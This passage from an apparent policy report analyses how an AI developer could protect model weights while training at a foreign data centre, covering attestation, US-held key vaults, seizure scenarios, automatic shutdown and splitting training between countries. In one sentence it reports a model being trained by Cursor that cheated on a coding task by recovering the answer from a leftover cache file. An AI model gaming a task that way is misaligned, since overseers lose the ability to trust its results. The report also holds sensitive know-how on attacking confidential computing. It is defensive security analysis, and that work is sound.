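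AMD lets cloud providers load their own attestation key, which shows whose machine signed a report. Shen and Qin note that the safe delivery of this key depends on the chip's original key, so it does not fix a compromised Milan chip.

During an open seizure, the owner can revoke every certificate for the site at once. The host then cannot obtain new keys through any vault that checks the revocation list, including one an employee forgot to shut down, but revocation does not remove keys that servers already hold.

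### Proving where a server is

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. The Ritual developer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data center.

Several projects try to close this gap. One ties the CPU's report to a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of which chips are in which buildings. Adding a machine requires evidence that takes effort to produce, such as a visit by witnesses or a tamper-evident radio tag, and then a majority vote.

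Researchers developed these location checks mainly for blockchain networks, where the worry is a stranger running a server at home and a data center is considered safe. A company training in Abu Dhabi can't make that assumption, because a server on the campus is within the host's reach. A location check could still expose covert copying if someone moved a server to a laboratory and tried to use it there. If soldiers seized the campus, however, the servers would still pass the check because they would be in the right building.

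### Enclosures and cameras

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server. It works against covert copying if the owner's inspectors check it often enough and the host can't make a convincing replacement. At SL5, RAND calls for weekly inspections for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. With thousands of servers and constant repairs, many broken seals would have innocent explanations, so inspectors would need to match each one to a repair that someone trustworthy had witnessed.

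Seals don't protect against a host that seizes the hardware openly and doesn't mind leaving evidence. An enclosure that erased its keys when someone opened it would protect the weights better. For SL5, RAND recommends putting the entire TEE inside a state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure and storing the weights only there. It asks for Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic equipment, although that standard stops at Level 4. More importantly, RAND knew of no such product for AI in 2024, and it acknowledged that a model's initial training might not be feasible inside one.

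Cameras are much easier to install. If the owner watches the video from another country, a technician with an unexplained device risks being seen by someone the host can't arrest. But a camera records only what is in front of it, and a server with an added part looks much like its neighbours. Attackers can also hack cameras. RAND cites a breach that exposed 150,000 of them in factories, jails and elsewhere. The host controls the power and the cables out of the country, so it can cut the video and blame a fault.

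An owner can limit that trick by withholding keys whenever the camera feed fails and inspecting the room before training resumes. Every genuine outage would then delay training. In a seizure, the cameras are useful for the few minutes of warning they might give, which is enough to switch off servers remotely if the connection still works.

### Guards who work for the owner

Guards are the most direct defense against a device that someone has to attach by hand. Even at SL3, RAND wants the AI company or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, to handle physical security. At SL5, it calls for several armed guards at all times and a rule that nobody, however senior, works on the machines alone. Khazna owns the building at the Abu Dhabi campus, so an American company would have to negotiate for its own guards in the lease.

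Such guards would make covert copying considerably harder. A host that wanted access would have to deceive them, recruit them or order them aside, and any of these could lead someone to warn the owner. But the guards live under the host's law, so the government can refuse their visas, forbid them to carry weapons, or threaten to jail them if they reveal a secret order. Rotating guards frequently from the United States would help, as would requiring two guards from different companies to report separately each day. A missing report would be a reason to withhold keys.

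Guards cannot hold a data center against an army, and no company should ask them to. In a seizure, the most useful thing they could do would be to cut the power before soldiers reached the servers. This would erase the weights and keys from memory and leave the host government with encrypted disks.

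## Encrypted storage with the keys kept in the United States

Encrypted disks protect a model only as long as the host government cannot get the key. Storing the key in a vault in the United States keeps it away from soldiers and local police. But a training run abroad has to contact that vault many times a day, and each time a machine within the host's reach receives something that unlocks weights. Two published designs show how an owner can release keys to machines it doesn't control, but both are for running a finished model rather than training one.

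### Two designs for releasing keys

NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated on 1 June 2026, is for developers that want to install a model on a customer's own servers. According to its *Introduction*, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and the customer keeps its data private.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for releasing a key. The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's software, encrypts the weights, and writes a release policy that specifies which hardware and software may receive the key. The customer's operator starts the machine. A verifier sends it a random number to include in its attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Once the attestation satisfies the policy, a key broker releases the key.

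In this flow the developer loads the keys into a vault on the customer's premises. That may be acceptable for a bank, but at a site in Abu Dhabi, whoever seized the disks could also reach the vault. The vault can be elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses products from Fortanix, a security company that offers both hosted and on-premises services, so keeping the keys in the United States is a variant of the published design.

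*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares three places for the vault. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but the cloud company could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the vault on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer must secure the connection and do some difficult engineering. The vault can also run inside the TEE, which keeps the key in protected memory. RAND's upper security levels effectively require this last option, but it would leave the key on a chip in the host country. The developer's own machine suits a site abroad better because it can be in the United States.

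| | NVIDIA's architecture | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Training abroad with keys in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Customer's machines or other storage | Usually the cloud company's storage | Disks at the site |
| Readable weights | Protected CPU and GPU memory | Inside the TEE | Protected CPU and GPU memory |
| Master key | Vault on the customer's premises | Cloud key service, developer's machine or TEE | Vault in Virginia |
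| Release policy | Developer writes it | Developer writes it | Owner's staff in the US write it |
| Power and network | Customer's operator | Cloud company | Site operator, and so the host |

The key vault's location matters less than who can change its access policy. A vault in Virginia adds little protection if an engineer in Abu Dhabi can edit the policy to allow themselves to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights, and makes the same edit.

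### Why training is harder

A server that runs a finished model needs a key at startup to open a file the owner encrypted at home, and it doesn't need to write the weights back. But a training site produces new secret files throughout the run and has to read them again after breakdowns. FFTrainer reports a 91% chance of a breakdown within three hours, which works out to about 19 breakdowns a day if they come at a steady rate.

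That rules out one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's better precautions, keeping the vault offline except when a machine has to decrypt the weights. It also makes training depend on the line to Virginia. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a machine that can't reach the vault to fail closed, stopping with an error rather than running unprotected, so a cable fault at the wrong moment would leave the whole cluster idle.

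Software updates are another difficulty. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires new fingerprints to be recorded and approved whenever the kernel, a driver or the main program changes. Engineers often patch training code in the middle of a run, so someone in the United States would have to approve each patch before the vault released keys to it. The owner must also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws. Otherwise the host could start a flawed version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the key arrived.

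Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly leave training out of scope. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also covers only inference. It uses an encrypted model that processes sample health data.

The nearest design that includes training is NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*. It is for organisations training a shared model on their separate machines, and it lists checkpoints on disk as one way the model could leak. A remote key broker releases the disk key after the CPU passes attestation, and a later check covers the GPU. But that key opens a whole disk partition, so it has to stay in the machine's memory while the partition is in use. The design also leaves the partitions for logs and user data unencrypted, so a program that saved a checkpoint to one of them by mistake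 would expose it to the host.

### A master key in Virginia

A key hierarchy reduces how much any one key on the site can open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the usual form, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the first. For training, the owner could give every checkpoint its own key and wrap them all under a master key that never leaves Virginia:

1. A server generates a random checkpoint key inside its TEE and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
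2. It wraps the checkpoint key with the public half of the master key. Anyone may know the public half, which can lock things but not unlock them.
3. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and erases the original.
4. To restart, a server sends its attestation and the wrapped key to Virginia. The vault unwraps the key with the private half and returns it, encrypted for that server alone.

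The site can then write checkpoints without keeping any key that reads them. The technique is well established. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) uses a file format called AGE that works this way to encrypt users' requests, though not checkpoints. Fresh keys also avoid a problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise. A cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and weights are very large.

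The arrangement depends heavily on the key service in Virginia. If each of 4,000 servers saved its own slice of the checkpoint under its own key, a full restart would require 4,000 key requests, and 19 restarts a day would require 76,000. Somebody would have to spot an illegitimate request among them. The owner could reduce the number by letting servers recover from copies in their neighbours' protected memory, so that only a replacement server needed a key.

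Another option is to run a key server at the training site. Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery* describes a program called the Coordinator, which generates one secret seed and derives every workload's keys from it. Workloads that restart can get their keys locally. If the Coordinator restarts, it loses the seed and waits for an operator to supply it again, according to Edgeless Systems' *recover coordinator*. The owner could keep that operator in the United States. But while the Coordinator is running, it holds a seed that can decrypt every file encrypted with keys derived from it.

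Limiting a deputy vault to the latest few checkpoints would help less than it seems to, because those are the checkpoints most worth stealing. The current weights are already in HBM, but keys in a server's ordinary memory are probably easier to steal, as TEE.fail showed. An owner that distrusts the host should accept the extra traffic to Virginia and do without a deputy.

### A seizure, step by step

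Suppose the owner uses this hierarchy, a contractor spends some weeks copying disks, and the host then seizes the site halfway through a run.

| Event | What the host holds | What the owner can still do | Can the host read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor copies disks | Encrypted checkpoints and wrapped keys | Stop the run and change keys, if it notices | No |
| Soldiers enter and cut the network | All the disks and the running servers | Refuse keys or destroy the master key, but not reach the servers | Not from the disks |
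| Host keeps the power on | Live weights in HBM, and any keys in server memory | Nothing on site, except through automatic shutdown | Only with a hardware attack or a software flaw |
| Host detains staff | Their passwords, devices and knowledge | Cancel their access to the vault | Yes, if one of them can open a running server or get a key released |
| Servers lose power | Encrypted disks and empty chips | Destroy the master key | No, unless it has already extracted weights or a key |

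If the owner discovers that the contractor copied the disks, re-encrypting the originals doesn't protect the copies, which still open with the old keys. The owner also has to destroy the old master key.

The owner's best chance to act is in the minutes between the first alarm and the network cut, when it can still order the servers to shut down. After the cut, training would continue until the next breakdown, on average a little over an hour later, and then stall for lack of a key. The stall alone would not protect the weights, because the servers would still be on and the weights might still be in HBM.

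The host's engineers would probably try a software attack first, but Asad and colleagues note that a snapshot of a confidential virtual machine's memory yields only encrypted data. If the machines stayed powered on, the engineers could then work on a hardware attack for weeks.

The host government may find it quicker to detain staff. NVIDIA disables remote login and the console on its training machines and removes every administrator account, so a detained engineer would have no password to give up. A frontier developer might find this setup hard to accept, because its engineers need to investigate faults in a live run. If the developer keeps emergency access, the host will look for the person who can use it.

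### Deletion by destroying the key

An owner that can't reach its disks can still make them unreadable by destroying the private master key, provided the only copy is in Virginia. Without that key, nobody can unwrap the keys that decrypt the checkpoints. This also works on files the owner has lost track of, including the contractor's copies.

Deleting or disabling the master key does not cut off a server that has already loaded the disk's key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server in Amazon's cloud. When the customer deletes or disables the master key, new requests to use it fail almost immediately, but the server can still read and write the disk because the disk's own key stays in the server's hardware until someone detaches the disk. The next attempt to attach it then fails.

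The same applies more strongly to weights in HBM, which the GPU has already decrypted and can use without a key. Destroying the master key therefore has to be combined with switching off the machines, but in a seizure the owner controls only the key.

Destroying a key is better than disabling it if the owner expects pressure later, since nobody can be forced to re-enable a key that no longer exists. But the owner also loses the checkpoints encrypted under it. Edgeless Systems similarly warns that users who lose its seed lose their data. Before using this option, an owner needs a recent checkpoint at home under a different key, or it may hesitate to discard months of training during a military seizure.

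Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until someone breaks into the key vault or finds a way to break the cipher. Destroying the master key removes the first danger. To guard against the second, the owner can wrap its keys with a method designed to resist quantum computers. The harm would also be somewhat limited if the host needed ten years to decrypt a checkpoint, because the model would be ten years old by then.

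### Automatic shutdown on loss of contact

The owner can't send a command when the connection is down, so it could program each confidential virtual machine to check for a signed message from Virginia every few minutes. If none arrived, the machine would erase its keys and reset its GPUs, which wipes their memory.

In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe a working system with some of these features. Their company, Manifold Labs, rents out GPUs that belong to anonymous strangers. Each machine gets its disk key from a vault at startup, after attestation, and has to attest again about every 72 minutes to keep receiving work. The vault also records the internet address from which a machine first attested. If the address ever changes, even for an innocent reason, the vault permanently refuses the key and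 the machine's owner has to request a new one. That rule is tolerable for disposable virtual machines, but a training site would lose its checkpoints if its telecoms provider changed the site's internet address.

At a training site, false alarms do much less damage if the automatic step erases only memory. The checkpoints stay on disk and the master key stays in Virginia, so the run can resume when the line comes back. If one false alarm a month takes two hours in lost work and reloading, the site loses about 0.3% of the month, far less than the 11% to 27% that confidential computing adds to each training step. People, not a timer, should decide whether to destroy the master key.

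However, the host could exploit the timer by cutting the cables every few days until the owner got tired of restarting and extended the limit from ten minutes to a day. A satellite link would make accidental outages rarer, though a government can jam it.

Pausing the machine is a worse problem. The server's software, which the confidential virtual machine doesn't trust, still decides when that machine runs. Asad and colleagues say their system can't prevent a refusal to run a workload. If soldiers reached the control software before the time limit, they could freeze every virtual machine, which would stop the programs inside from erasing anything. The weights would remain in HBM as long as the GPUs had power and nobody reset them.

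A separate hardware timer that cuts the power would not depend on that software, but the owner would have to protect it from tampering, and the host would try to disable it first. The time limit also has to be short, because although attacking HBM might take weeks, a competent administrator might freeze the machines in a few minutes.

### Whom the host can order

A government that prefers to avoid soldiers can use legal orders, and what it gets depends on who receives them.

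The local operator can give the host government the least, because under NVIDIA's design it never holds keys or readable weights. The government can order it to hand over every disk, copy network traffic, keep the servers on and say nothing to the owner, but this yields only encrypted data. The operator can also let in the government's technicians. If they extract a key that lets them forge an attestation, the vault may send them the keys that decrypt the weights.

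The host government is more likely to get the keys by pressuring the company itself. If the owner has arranged for the local subsidiary to hold no key, the subsidiary can truthfully say so. The host can then threaten the American parent's licence, its local assets or its access to a site worth billions of dollars. The parent can refuse to hand over the keys, but refusing may be expensive. Storing the keys in the United States keeps that decision there, but does not guarantee that the parent will refuse.

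The host government could get the weights without asking for the key. It could order the company to approve a new version of the training software that also writes out readable weights, giving a safety inspection or local audit rules as the official reason. The vault would then release keys to the new version as normal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which let a second team compile the same source code and check that it gets an identical program. This catches anything added during the build but not a harmful change in the source code itself, so reviewers outside the host's reach have to read every change before approving it.

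Employees within the host government's reach are the weakest point. The government can jail an engineer until they cooperate, or secretly order one to ask an unsuspecting colleague in the United States for what looks like a routine approval. The owner's best protection is to ensure that nobody in the host country can release a key, edit the policy, sign software or log in to a running machine, even under threat. The owner should suspend these powers for visiting executives when they board the plane, and require at least two people in the United States to agree to any exception.

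The owner should also tell the host about these limits in advance, since they discourage coercion only if the host believes they are real. An engineer whose interrogators doubt the limits is in a very bad position, which is a good reason to keep few staff on site and to avoid giving them even the appearance of control over keys.

### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Most of these dangers would disappear if the chips never had to decrypt the weights. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for frontier training. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing a 128-token prompt with the small model Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight. An unprotected H100 should need roughly a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes a single chip about 10,000 times slower. At that rate, a two-month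 training run would take more than 1,600 years. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar system took 366.4 seconds on one H100 while encrypting only the user's prompt and leaving the weights readable. Even the 1,600-year estimate is too low, because encrypting the weights as well would make most of the multiplications slower, and training requires further calculations to update the weights. Secure multi-party computation splits the secret among several parties that calculate together. Fan and colleagues note that it needs many rounds of communication and large data transfers, and that it generally relies on the parties not colluding. At least one party would have to be outside the host country, so every training step would have to wait for traffic across the border.

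## Finishing the model at home and withholding the final checkpoint

A site abroad has to decrypt any weights it trains, so a company might decide that the site should never have its best ones. The company would do most of the main training abroad, then send the checkpoint to the United States. There it would complete the main training, which produces a base model, and do all of the post-training, which uses reinforcement learning (RL) and other methods to turn the base model into a finished one. The finished weights would never go back to the host country, even to serve customers there.

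Nobody is known to have tried finishing a model at home as a defence against a host government. No developer appears to have announced a plan to do so, and the published terms for the Abu Dhabi campus don't mention one. The closest policy paper, from Brookings, covers which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions and counts both training models and running them for research as sensitive work, but it doesn't suggest dividing a training run.

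### The copy left behind

A trillion-parameter model in bf16, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the company also needs the optimizer states. A typical setup keeps two running averages for each weight and a more precise copy of the weight itself, at four bytes each. Together with the bf16 weights, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 14 terabytes.

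Moving the model home is easy. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer the weights in about 160 seconds and the full checkpoint in about 19 minutes.

A company that finishes training at home may still leave a copy of the weights abroad. It can delete its files and destroy the keys to the encrypted checkpoints, but neither step helps if someone has already read the weights from a running machine. Deleting the optimizer states wouldn't help much either, because developers who build on open models usually start from the weights alone and let the optimizer gather new statistics. The company should therefore assume that the host may have everything up to the last checkpoint produced abroad.

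### How little the last stretch adds

How much is missing from that checkpoint depends on where the company stops. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, in the paper that introduced their Chinchilla model, gives a rough idea:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives these predictions:

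| Share of the data | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 billion | 1.972 |
| 90% | 1.26 trillion | 1.942 |
| 100% | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |

The last tenth of the data lowers the loss by only 0.005, and the whole second half lowers it by 0.035. A thief with a thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could also complete the last tenth of training in under two days. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the remaining 140 billion tokens would need about 6 × 10²² operations. A current frontier model is much larger and its constants would differ, but extra data still brings diminishing returns.

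The formula probably understates the value of the last stretch of training. Developers lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, towards the end of a run, and the loss usually falls faster as they do. The DeepMind researchers fitted their formula to runs that had completed this decay, so 1.972 is the predicted loss for a run designed to end at 700 billion tokens. A checkpoint taken at the same point in a longer run, with the learning rate still high, would have a higher loss. But whoever stole it could continue training while lowering the learning rate, given suitable text and some computing power.

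The data the company uses in the last stretch of training may matter more than the length of that stretch. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed a 30-billion-parameter base model through five stages of training and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The second stage used a lower learning rate and better text. Over the last third of that stage, the model's average on ordinary knowledge, maths and coding tests rose by 2.31 points, but its success rate on the software problems rose by only 0.73 points, to 10.15%.

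The third stage added longer texts and records of AI agents working through tasks, and the success rate rose to 27.30%. The last two stages brought it to 30.65%. Qin and colleagues changed the data and the text length together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that a company should choose its stopping point based on the data. A company that saves its best data for the end and stops the foreign run before using any of it withholds far more than the Chinchilla formula implies. Moving the last 10% of training home would achieve very little if the data mix stayed the same.

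### What post-training adds

The stronger case for withholding rests on post-training. Qin and colleagues also compared the base and finished versions of two open models on the same software problems:

| Model | Base, one attempt | Base, at least one success in eight | Finished, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

The comparison is loose, because the base models continued from the first few steps of another model's attempt while the finished models worked in the ordinary way. Much of the gain seems to come from reliability. MiMo's base version made no change to the code in 35% of its attempts, compared with under 2% for the finished version. The finished version was about twice as likely to make a valid change after a failed test.

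The middle column is less reassuring for the owner, because a base model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has some of the ability that post-training makes reliable. A host with spare chips could have it attempt problems many times, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train it on those.

Frontier developers have made large gains through post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training alone. A foreign government that had stolen the base model at the start would have had none of those improvements, but it would have had the starting point for all of them. OpenAI could not have replaced that starting point without training a new base model.

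The share of compute that goes into post-training varies widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open research models. The 32-billion-parameter base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including some early fine-tuning, and the later training of its reasoning version took about 97,000, or 8% of the total. The share was much higher for Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's own training accounted for about 85% of the model's total compute, according to a launch graphic that Creeta describes in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. That share includes some further training of the base as well as RL.

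The base model still matters when RL follows pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small chess models to study how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With small budgets, extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. For larger models, more RL barely improved the chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Small chess models are very different from frontier language models, but the result is a reason to doubt that a stolen base model is worthless until someone finishes training it.

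### What the host could rebuild

A host with only the base model would have to do its own post-training, and much of the method is public. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter base model without any human-written solutions. They gave the model maths problems and rewarded correct answers in the right format. They did this in three stages, and after the first stage they also fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct solutions. They used 320 H200 GPUs. The US government licensed more than 100 times as many chips (35,000) for G42 in November 2025.

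Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar work on coding. The company took Kimi K2.5, trained it further on mostly code, and then used RL to train it on realistic programming tasks.

| Project | Starting model | Test | Result | Best rival in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-1T base | AIME 2026, a school maths competition | 93.2% | 98.3% (GPT-5.5) |
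| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-1T base | IMOAnswerBench, olympiad problems | 75.5% | 91.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench, Cursor's own coding tasks | 61.3% | 63.9% (GPT-5.4) |

Kimi K2.5 itself scored 36.0% on CursorBench. Moonshot had already post-trained that version, so the gap shows how much an outsider can improve a competent model in one field, not how much a raw base model must improve to become a finished product.

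Both projects suggest that a capable team could get most of the way to frontier performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The gap is small on the easier maths test and much wider on the harder one, where the owner's unpublished methods probably matter more. Newer models have overtaken the rivals in the table, so these results measure the gap to the early to mid-2026 frontier.

A host that steals the base model also gains more if the model is large. After the first stage of RL, Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 65.3%. The host would be stealing a very large, well-trained base, which is the part that is hardest for a small country to make for itself.

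Published papers can also help a newcomer avoid expensive failures. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, a standard setup collapsed within about 800 steps because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them rounded numbers slightly differently, and the errors built up. Their paper gives the correction. A host could also fine-tune the stolen base on solutions written by a stronger model. Tang and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 78.4% on a maths test using only 100,000 of their model's solutions.

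Broad, reliable competence would be harder to copy. Cursor trains its model with the same tools its customers use, on infrastructure that can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated computers per cluster. For its next model, it created 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one of the tasks that went wrong, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring tools to catch this kind of cheating, but a team without Cursor's experience might reward it for weeks.

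Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. This is a serious obstacle for a university but a smaller one for a government with a sovereign wealth fund and tens of thousands of chips, though such a government would still need engineers who have done frontier post-training before.

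The finished weights also contain only part of what the owner has learned. Morrison and colleagues found that development, such as trial runs and failed experiments, took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at all three companies it examined. A company that keeps post-training at home also withholds the results of these experiments, provided it doesn't run them on the foreign cluster to save money.

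### How much computing has to stay home

Post-training at home requires chips in the United States, and the company went abroad in large part because it was short of places to put them there. If post-training takes 8% of the computing, as it did for Olmo 3, the company needs only a modest American cluster to finish a model trained mostly in Abu Dhabi, but if it takes 85%, the foreign site contributes little. The plan protects the model most when post-training takes a large share of the computing, which is also when training abroad frees up the least American capacity.

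A company short of American chips would be tempted to send part of the RL back abroad. RL alternates between generating answers and updating the weights. Generation takes far more computing, and it used 87% of the energy in post-training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Generation is also easy to move because it resembles ordinary serving. Cursor, for example, generated answers in clusters in both the United States and Europe while training Composer 2.

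But the clusters that generate answers need the current weights. After each training step, Cursor sent them only the changes since the previous version, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, and each cluster rebuilt the complete weights from those changes. If one of those clusters were in the host country, the host could collect every improvement as it was made. So all the generation would have to stay at home as well.

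The developer could also train its best model entirely in the United States. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A cluster of 35,000 GB300 chips running at 40% of its peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A developer with one such cluster at home could use its foreign site for smaller models and for serving customers. Training entirely at home is simpler than moving a partly trained model across the world, and it also keeps the base model out of the host's reach. Starting abroad and finishing at home makes more sense for a run too large for any American site the developer can get.

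### Dividing the model between countries

Another way to protect the base model is to train it in two countries at once, so that neither site ever holds all of it. But most methods for training across distant sites are data-parallel, which means each site has a complete copy of the model, so the host would have all of it from the first day. Newer versions, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let the sites exchange weight updates only once every few hundred steps. This suits slow connections, but each site still has a complete copy.

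Sharded training protects the weights less than it appears to, because the chips fetch the weight slices they lack during every step. Weights stored in Virginia would still pass through chips in Abu Dhabi.

Splitting the model by layers could work. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results, called activations, to the next. The foreign site could hold the lower half and the American site the upper half. Activations would cross the border in one direction and the corresponding corrections in the other, while each site kept its own weights.

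| Method | What the host's site holds | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | The whole model | Corrections to every weight |
| Sharded | A slice, plus the rest as each step needs it | The weights themselves |
| Split by layers | Its own layers only | Activations and their corrections |
| Split within each layer | Part of every layer | Activations, at every layer |

Splitting within layers is impractical over long distances. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, which takes light in a fibre at least 55 milliseconds. A 60-layer model split this way would need dozens of crossings for each batch, whereas putting whole layers at each site needs one in each direction.

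The traffic would be heavy but manageable. If each token's activations consist of 7,168 two-byte numbers, a plausible width for a trillion-parameter model, about 14 kilobytes per token cross the border in each direction. Training on 15 trillion tokens in 60 days means processing about 2.9 million tokens per second, which requires roughly 330 gigabits per second each way. Four links like the one that carried the finished checkpoint home in minutes would have to run almost full for two months.

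The delay in sending data between the sites would matter less than the volume of data. If the software divides each training step into many small batches, the American site can work on one while the next is on its way. The extra waiting might lengthen a 20-second step by 1%. The company would have to lease the cable capacity, probably under a private contract. A damaged cable would stop the run unless the company had paid for a second route.

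No one appears to have published a test of such a split between two countries at frontier scale. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, studied a related problem, in which strangers train a model together and each holds only some of its layers. A participant who kept leaving and rejoining might eventually collect all of them. To prevent this, the system regularly scrambles the boundary between neighbouring layers. It multiplies the weights on one side by a random matrix T and those on the other side by its inverse:

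(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The scrambling doesn't change the model's output, but a layer copied on Monday no longer fits one copied on Friday, because their matrices don't cancel. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. When they assembled the model from layers copied at different times, it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch to the same standard. In separate tests on GPT-2 models, the scrambling added 1.6% to training time.

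These results transfer only partly to a host government. Long and colleagues ran everything on a single machine and assumed that most participants were honest and that an attacker controlled only a small share of the computers. A host government controls every machine at its site. If all the layers were there, it could copy them at the same moment and they would fit together. The scrambling helps only if some layers always stay in the United States, and then mainly against a host that steals the layers at its site and gets the American layers from a spy months later.

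The host could also try to replace the missing half by attaching new layers to the lower ones it already has and training only the new ones. If it had recorded the traffic, it could use the activations it sent and the corrections that came back to learn something about how the upper layers respond. The 60% figure can't be used to estimate how much training this would take, because Long and colleagues repaired layers that were all present but mismatched. If the company kept only a few layers at home, replacing them would presumably take little training. But keeping half of them at home means doing about half of the training in the United States.

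A model split this way is also poorly suited to RL. A model generates an answer one token at a time, so every token would need a round trip of at least 110 milliseconds. Olmo 3's reasoning models generated answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so an answer of that length would take over 18 minutes. The company would have to reunite the layers in the United States before starting post-training.

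### What stays exposed

| Asset | Finishing at home | Finishing at home and splitting by layers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Never in the host country | Never in the host country |
| Post-training data, tasks and methods | At home, if the experiments are too | At home, if the experiments are too |
| Base model | Exposed up to the last foreign checkpoint | Only the foreign layers exposed |
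| Main training data | Exposed, except what the company saves for the end | Exposed if the foreign site handles the text |
| Model design and training software | Exposed | Mostly exposed |

Finishing the model at home protects the finished weights equally well against covert copying and open seizure, because the protection doesn't depend on the owner noticing a theft or on a chip resisting attack. It doesn't protect the base model. A host that secretly copies the base model can begin its own post-training while the owner is still finishing the original. A host that seizes the site halfway through the run gets a weaker model, but also the chips to continue training it.

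A stolen base model also has little or no safety training for the thief to remove. It probably already contains most of the final model's factual knowledge, including anything dangerous in its training data about pathogens or computer attacks. A company could leave the dangerous material out of the foreign training run and add it in the United States, if at all.

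## What US control of the weights is worth if a local copy exists

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

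The episode showed that Washington can take a frontier model out of use almost overnight. But the order worked because Anthropic could switch off the service. If a foreign government had already held a copy of Mythos 5, it could have kept running the model during the 19 days when most of Anthropic's customers could not use it.

### What the June order required

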